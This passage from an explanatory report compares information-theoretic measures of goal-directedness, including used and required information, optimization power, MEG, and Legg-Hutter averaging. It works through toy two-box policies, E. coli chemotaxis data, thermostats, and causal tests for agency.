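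Suppose the creature knows where the source is now. The source is more likely to stay there than to move to either neighbouring place, so the creature has the best chance of catching it by going there. But if the creature then finds that the source is one step away, it cannot tell on which side. If it goes one step to the side instead, its distance from the source will be 0, 1 or 2, and each distance identifies a single place. An information-seeking creature therefore always stands next to the most likely place, while a food-seeking creature always goes to that place. A hybrid goes there only when it knows where the source was, and otherwise chooses whichever place will give it the most information. The table gives the share of time each creature spends exactly at the source.

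| Strategy | x = 0.26 | x = 0.30 | x = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| Hybrid | 36% | 31% | 27% |
| Food-seeking | 35% | 33% | 31% |

The information-seeking creature always knows the most about where the source is, but it catches it more often than the others only when the source moves most unpredictably. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that information and utility have no simple relation.

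Their bits measure what the creature knows about the source, not how strongly its actions depend on the world, so the result does not contradict the claim that each level of success has a minimum. It is also compatible with the parsimony hypothesis that organisms take in no more information than they need. But it shows that one cannot rank these creatures as pursuers of food by how much they know about where the food is.

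### Counting the bits a system uses

Grading systems by their used information instead would allow two systems that face the same boxes to get different scores. But changing the odds would still change the score of a system that always finds the food, because it uses as many bits as its success requires. A higher score also doesn't mean that a system pursues its goal better. The system that notices food only on the left uses 0.31 bits and eats three times in four, while the system with the poor nose uses 0.28 bits and eats four times in five.

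If the food is always on the left, the system that sniffs at the lids and the one that always opens the left box both use zero bits. We can tell them apart by measuring the most information each would use under any odds of the food being on the left. This maximum is the capacity of the channel from the state to the action. However often the food is actually on the left, the capacity is 1 bit for the system that sniffs, 0.28 bits for the one with the poor nose, and zero for the one that always opens the left box.

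Capacity describes the system much better than required information does, although the number of boxes still limits it. It includes behaviour in situations that may never occur naturally, so measuring it requires an experiment. But it leaves out the goal, so a system that always opens the empty box also has a capacity of 1 bit, and a weathercock that can point in eight directions has a capacity of 3 bits.

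### Comparing the bits needed with the bits used

The measure depends on the goal again if we divide the information that a system's success requires by the information the system uses. This ratio resembles semantic efficiency, but its numerator is a minimum over all policies. The system that reliably opens the empty box scores zero, because never eating requires no information. The system that notices food only on the left scores 0.19/0.31, or about 0.6. The system with the poor nose scores 1 at equal odds, because it uses no more information than its success requires.

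Bacteria provide a real example of this comparison. *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a new, random direction. It runs for longer when the concentration of an attractant is rising, so on average it drifts up the gradient. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, derived a limit on how fast a cell can drift with a given amount of information:

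v/v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D).

Here v is the drift speed, v₀ the swimming speed, and I the rate, in bits per second, at which the cell gets information about changes in concentration. D measures how quickly the cell strays from its course during a run. F, a number between 0 and 1, depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles and was 0.53 for a typical cell.

To measure the information rate, they held cells in place and changed the concentration around them by 10%. They recorded how an enzyme near the start of the cell's signalling pathway responded, and how much its activity fluctuated when the concentration was constant. They also tracked free-swimming cells to measure the concentration changes the cells encountered and how fast the cells drifted up gradients of different steepness.

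An *E. coli* cell acquires only about 0.002 bits per second where the concentration rises by about 10% per millimetre, and about 0.035 where it rises by about 50% per millimetre. It would need about 1 bit per second to tell before every tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling, so it climbs with very weak evidence about its direction.

The cells drifted at 66% of the highest speed possible with the information they acquire. Since this maximum speed grows with the square root of the information, a cell could in principle drift equally fast with 0.66², or about 44%, of that information. In *Information efficiency of bacterial chemotaxis*, Mattingly, Kamino and Zhang present the relation as the information required for a given speed, which grows as the square of the speed.

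The true ratio of required to used information may be higher than 44%, because that figure is a share of the information that reaches an enzyme inside the cell, and some of this may be lost before it affects the cell's movements. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* also points out that the earlier measurements included information about past changes in concentration, which does not help the cell to climb. Part of the apparent surplus could be this kind of information.

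The minimum is also calculated for the cell's existing pattern of runs and tumbles. With the best possible pattern, F would rise from 0.53 to 1, and the same drift speed would require only about 12% of the information the cell acquires. That pattern may not be best in other environments. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that more frequent tumbling may be better in semisolid agar, where cells must turn to escape from traps. As with Polani's grid, the information required depends on how much of the body one treats as part of the task.

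These measurements show why the ratio is better than a plain count. The same cells acquire sixteen times as much information in the steepest gradient tested as in the shallowest. The ratio hardly changes, because the information required for their speed also grows with the square of the steepness. The ratio therefore seems to describe something about the bacterium. It also lends some support to the parsimony hypothesis, since *E. coli* acquires only about 2.3 times the minimum for its speed and swimming pattern, but this is evidence about one behaviour in one species.

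But the ratio measures how economically a system uses information, not how goal-directed it is. A system that always finds food among eight boxes scores 1, and so does one that chooses between two boxes and finds the food four times in five. A bird that used ten times as much information as its success required would score below the bacterium, however well it found its seeds. For a stone, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The ratio can also change with how often the food is in each place. If the food is on the left nine times in ten, the system with the poor nose still uses about 0.1 bits, but its success now requires none, so its ratio drops from 1 to zero.

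### Holding the task fixed

Another fix is to compare systems only on the same task. If every system faces two boxes with equal odds, for example, differences between their scores must come from the systems.

However, when the task is fixed, this is a way of grading the systems by their results. A higher success rate never requires less information than a lower one, so ranking by bits cannot put a less successful system above a more successful one. Using bits does change the spacing between systems, and it gives the same score to all systems that do no better than the best blind policy.

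The systems must also have the same actions available, or Polani's two agents would still get very different scores. To remove that difference, an observer has to include the agent's body in the description of the task. The observer can then compare two controllers that could run the same robot, or two thermostats that could heat the same house, but not a bacterium and a bird, because their bodies and tasks both differ.

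### Averaging over many environments

A broader comparison would test each system in many environments and average the results. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this for intelligence in 2007. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where V(π,μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. For a grade of goal-directedness, one could replace V with the information required for the system's success in each environment.

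This works well in the two-box world. Suppose we give equal weight to three environments, in which the food is always on the left, always on the right, or equally likely to be on either side. A system that always opens the left box scores zero in all three. A system that sniffs at the lids needs 1 bit when the food could be on either side and none otherwise, so it averages ⅓ of a bit. The average separates the two systems even if the food never moves in the environment they actually live in.

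The ranking of other systems depends on the weights. Suppose some pairs of boxes have airtight glass lids and others have opaque lids with holes. A system that finds food by sight succeeds only with the glass lids, and one that finds it by smell succeeds only with the opaque lids. If the pairs with opaque lids get 70% of the weight, the system that uses smell scores 0.7 bits and the one that uses sight scores 0.3 bits. Giving 70% to the pairs with glass lids instead reverses the ranking.

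Giving every environment equal weight does not solve the problem. The proof by Harwood and colleagues implies that if all dynamics are equally likely, every fixed deterministic policy earns the same reward on average. For every machine that rewards "always press red", an equally likely one rewards "always press blue" just as much. Only a system that learns from experience can do better. A bacterium that climbs gradients would get no credit for following a rule that works in real chemistry but fails in most imaginable worlds.

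Legg and Hutter avoid this by favouring simple environments. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, but that length depends on the programming language, and no general procedure can calculate it. Their environments also supply the reward, so the system is graded on many goals that it may not have. A bird that ignores everything except food would do badly in environments that reward it for collecting red pebbles, however persistently it looked for food. A test of how well a system pursues a particular goal would have to keep that goal fixed and vary only the circumstances.

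A biologist could do this by averaging over the forests where a species of bird lives, weighting each kind of forest by how common it is. The result would distinguish a bird that can find its seeds in any of these forests from one that has learned a single route. But bacteria live in a different range of environments and pursue a different goal, so their average would come from a different set of tasks. Even a large difference between the two averages could reflect the habitats rather than the organisms.

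## The measures applied to the same simple systems

Every system in the two-box world faces the same task, so if one system scores differently on different measures, the difference must come from the measures. The comparison below is original to this report and based on the published definitions. It covers four policies, first with the food equally likely to be in either box, then with the food in the left box nine times in ten.

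Each measure has its own baseline. Used information compares a system's actions in each state with its own average behaviour. Required information is zero for any success rate that a blind policy can reach. Optimization power needs a default, which here is opening either box with equal chance, and MEG uses the same baseline.

Let q be the share of rounds in which the system eats. With two boxes, the measures have simple formulas:

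- Used information is H(A) − H(A|S).
- Required information is H(S) − H(q), or zero if a blind policy eats at least as often.
- Average optimization power is q × 1 bit. A random choice finds food half the time, so a meal is worth 1 bit and a miss is worth nothing.
- MEG is 1 − H(q), because the best prediction based on the goal is that the system opens the box with the food with probability q.

The entropy H(S) is 1 bit at equal odds and 0.47 bits at nine to one. H(0.9) is also 0.47 bits.

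| Food on the left | Policy | Used information | Required information | Optimization power | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always opens the box with the food | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 50% | Opens it 90% of the time | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 |
| 50% | Always opens the empty box | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
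| 50% | Always opens the left box | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 90% | Always opens the box with the food | 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 | 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 90% | Opens it 90% of the time | 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 |
| 90% | Always opens the empty box | 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 90% | Always opens the left box | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 |

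The system that opens the box with the food 90% of the time is equally accurate for both boxes. When the food is in the left box in 90% of rounds, the system opens that box in 82% of rounds (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so H(A) is 0.68 bits.

The policy that always finds the food gets the highest score on every measure in the table, although the policy that always opens the empty box sometimes ties with it. If we leave out the policy that always opens the empty box, no two measures rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The measures then differ only in which policies get equal scores and how far apart the other scores are.

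The measures do not agree on every policy. At odds of nine to one, the system with the poor nose ranks above the system that always opens the left box on used information, at about 0.1 bits against zero. It ranks lower on optimization power, at 0.8 bits against 0.9, and on MEG, at 0.28 against 0.53. Required information is zero for both. The rankings conflict because they reflect different concepts, as the system with the poor nose is more sensitive to the world but less successful.

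### How the measures treat mistakes

Optimization power and MEG both use a random choice as the baseline. When a random choice gets a meal half the time, a system that gets one 90% of the time scores 0.9 bits of optimization power but only 0.53 bits of MEG. Optimization power gives 1 bit for each meal and 0 for each miss. MEG gives log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits for each meal and log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits for each miss, which averages 0.53. MEG's value for a miss is negative because a miss counts against the goal as an explanation of the system's behaviour.

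This also explains why a blind system gets half a bit of optimization power at equal odds. Repeating the task removes most of this credit for luck. If we rank runs of ten rounds by the number of meals, a blind system averages only 1.1 bits out of a possible 10. But when the food is on the left nine times in ten, a system that always opens the left box still scores about 7 bits per run.

### The system that never eats

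The policy that always opens the empty box gets the highest score in the table on used information and MEG, and zero on the other two measures. No change of baseline would remove this disagreement, because the measures capture different properties, namely sensitivity, success and predictability. The policy's actions depend entirely on where the food is, it never succeeds, and anyone who assumes that it avoids food can predict it perfectly.

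Small changes to the definitions would change these results, however. With the sign correction that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, this system's MEG is −1 bit. Its required information would be 1 bit instead of zero if the definition used exactly a given success rate instead of at least that rate. Salge and Polani discuss this choice for their ten-place treasure hunt. An agent needs some information about where the treasure is to do worse than chance at finding it. They keep "at least", so every success rate below chance requires no information. When all places are equally likely, the version with "exactly" gives the same number as MEG at every success rate. For an agent that never finds the treasure among ten places, both are 0.15 bits.

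Their simulations also show a milder gap between sensitivity and success, in which agents use more information than their success rate requires. Agents that search alone use 0.042 bits, the minimum for their success rate. In another version, the treasure sometimes moves and each agent sees 30% of the others' choices. These agents succeed about 32% of the time and use about 0.45 bits, although 0.26 would be enough for that success rate. Salge and Polani attribute the surplus to false beliefs that spread as agents copy each other.

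### A habit that suits the odds

The policy that always opens the left box is blind, so its used information is always zero. Its MEG is zero at equal odds but 0.53 bits at nine to one, because "it wants the food" now predicts most of its choices better than a coin toss does. Most of this disagreement comes from the baseline. For a single choice between two boxes,

MEG = I(S;A) + [1 − H(A)] − misfit.

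The middle term is how much the system favours one box over the other, which we can call its habit. The misfit is the average divergence between the system's actual behaviour and the best prediction based on the goal. These are the figures when the food is on the left nine times in ten:

| Policy | Used information | Habit | Misfit | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the box with the food | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |
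| Opens it 90% of the time | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Always opens the left box | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The last two systems have the same MEG for different reasons. One chooses by smell and goes to the left box more often because the food is usually there. The other has a very strong habit of going left, so predictions based on the goal are wrong whenever the food is on the right.

Engineers face the same choice of baseline in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A common method penalises the program for departing from a fixed reference policy that chooses all actions equally often. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) studies a version that also adjusts the reference policy. For a given policy, the average penalty is smallest when the reference is the program's own average behaviour,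 and it then equals the mutual information between states and actions. *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to linear control problems.

The practical reason for the change, Archer and colleagues explain, is that a uniform reference encourages a program to try all actions equally, which limits how well it explores. Leibfried and Grau-Moya found that, in simulated robots, the adjustable reference was competitive with a leading method that used a fixed one, and sometimes did better. This is evidence about how to train a program, and it does not settle which reference is better for grading.

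We can make the same change to MEG by comparing the goal's predictions with the system's average behaviour. At nine to one, the system that always finds the food then scores 0.47 bits and the one that finds it 90% of the time scores 0.21 bits, the same as their used information. The system that always opens the left box scores −0.47 bits, which means that an observer would predict its behaviour better from its habit than by assuming a goal. Yudkowsky's coin that always lands heads fails in the same way.

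This seems the fairer baseline for deciding whether a goal explains behaviour, since anyone who watched for long enough would notice a habit. But it can understate how goal-directed a system is when the system has the habit because of its goal.

### Two thermostats

Suppose a house needs heating on cold days but not on mild ones, and a working thermostat turns the heating on and off accordingly. In an identical house, the thermostat is stuck on. If nine winter days in ten are cold, the stuck thermostat keeps its house comfortable 90% of the time. It is like the system that always opens the left box, while the working thermostat is like the system that always finds the food.

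Used information distinguishes the working thermostat from the jammed one because only the working one responds to the weather. Required information also distinguishes them, but only because the working thermostat is more successful. If it made the wrong choice on one day in ten, both would score zero on required information. MEG gives the jammed thermostat about half the score of the working one.

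With optimization power, the jammed thermostat scores 90% as much as the working one, whatever the default. If the default is no heating, only one day in ten would be comfortable, so a comfortable day scores 3.32 bits, and the working and jammed thermostats average 3.32 and 2.99 bits. If the default is constant heating, they average 0.15 and 0.14 bits. The default changes the scores about twentyfold, but when there are only two outcomes, average optimization power always ranks systems by their success rates.

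The amount of information also depends on which temperature it is about. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a house whose owner sets the heating or cooling each morning according to the temperature outside. If the settings are correct apart from random errors, the temperature inside does not depend on the temperature outside. Suppose outside temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and the errors in the setting have a standard deviation of half a degree. The setting then carries 4 bits of information about the outside temperature. If other random influences on the room are as large as these errors, the setting carries only about a thousandth of a bit about the resulting room temperature.

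An observer who compared the setting with the room temperature afterwards would therefore conclude that the thermostat hardly responds to anything. Used information avoids this mistake because it is calculated from the state of the world when the system chooses its action. For an ordinary thermostat that measures the room, that state is the room's temperature before the heating has had time to change it.

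If every day is cold, both thermostats leave the heating on all winter. Their behaviour is then identical, so they score the same on all four measures. Both have zero used and required information and the maximum score for optimization power and MEG.

### Telling the two apart

A single mild day can distinguish the thermostats, because the working one will turn the heating off. If one day in ten is mild, an observer needs to allow 29 days for a 95% chance of seeing one. Holding a candle near each temperature sensor is quicker. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a similar reason for assuming a goal. Assuming a goal works best when we can disturb a system so much that its next steps are hard to predict, but can still predict the outcome.

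A longer experiment could include equal numbers of cold and mild days. Each thermostat would then be equivalent to its counterpart at equal odds. The working one would score 1 bit on every measure, while the jammed one would score half a bit of optimization power and zero on the other measures. All the measures would therefore rank the working thermostat above the jammed one, even though they use different baselines. The experiment would not remove their conceptual disagreement about a thermostat wired backwards, which heats the house only on mild days. Like the system that always opens the empty box, it would score 1 bit on used information and MEG and zero on the other two measures.

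Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, shows that intervening can reveal differences that observation misses. She applied many measures to 97 simulated agents with small evolved networks, all of which could follow every path in their training task. One measure was roughly how uncertain an agent's internal state and movements remain once its recent sensory inputs are known. Agents evolved for the same version of the task had almost identical scores when she calculated this from their ordinary behaviour, but their scores varied substantially when she gave them every possible sequence of inputs equally often. These were measures of autonomy rather than goal-directedness, but the contrast is like that between the two thermostats over a uniformly cold winter.

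Whether a test can tell a working thermostat from a jammed one depends on what the test changes. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is good at blocking water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They apply the same test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater now cools the room. A working thermostat does not adapt to this change, so by their definition it is not an agent on its own. A jammed thermostat does not adapt either, so separating the two requires changing the temperature that the thermostat senses, not what the heater does.

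Kenton and colleagues would count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change. Part of the goal-directedness would then lie outside the device, where none of the four scores in the table would measure it.

Their test can also identify a system whose habit comes from its goal. In their main example, a mouse chooses between left and right on slippery ground. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it always chooses right, it gets the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of rounds. Its used information is then zero, the same as for a toy mouse that can only turn right.

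If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the toy mouse's success rate drops to 30%. A real mouse can learn to choose left and get back to 70%. Within each set of rounds, its choice still doesn't depend on where the cheese is in a given round. But if we treat the side where the cheese usually is as the state, and both sides are equally likely, the mouse's learned choice carries 1 bit of information about that state. Used information can detect this kind of learning if the record covers several arrangements of the cheese.

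MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no, whereas MEG gives a degree. They also point out that the test's answer can depend on which variables the analyst labels as mechanisms, the rules that determine how everything else behaves. The algorithm identifies the mouse as an agent only when the model includes these labels, although the causal models with and without them are essentially the same.

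Interventions can also mislead. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares goals with dispositions such as fragility, which philosophers have tried to define by what would happen in a test. In one example, a cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, although catching it had been its goal. Likewise, a thermostat with a safety switch that disables it whenever a window opens would fail a test that involved opening a window, even if it had worked perfectly until then.

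The opposite mistake is possible too. Tugby discusses the philosopher David Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but breaks when struck, because someone nearby hates the noise it makes and tears it apart. Similarly, a jammed thermostat might seem to pass a test if a neighbour lit a stove whenever the room got cold. Tugby doubts that anyone can rule out all such cases without making the definition circular. This is a serious problem for a definition of goal-directedness but less so for an experiment, because an experimenter can warm the sensor with the window shut and watch the thermostat's switch instead of the room's temperature.
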